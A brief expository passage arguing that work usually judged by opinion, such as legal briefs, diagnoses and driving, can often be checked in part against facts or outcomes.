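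Many tasks that people judge by opinion can also be checked, at least partly, against facts or outcomes. Graders can check a legal brief's citations against the cases, even if they have to judge its argument by opinion. They can compare a doctor's diagnosis with what later happens to the patient. If a driver misjudges her distance from trucks, a distance sensor and a record of near misses would reveal the error, even if every passenger and every other driver approved of her driving.
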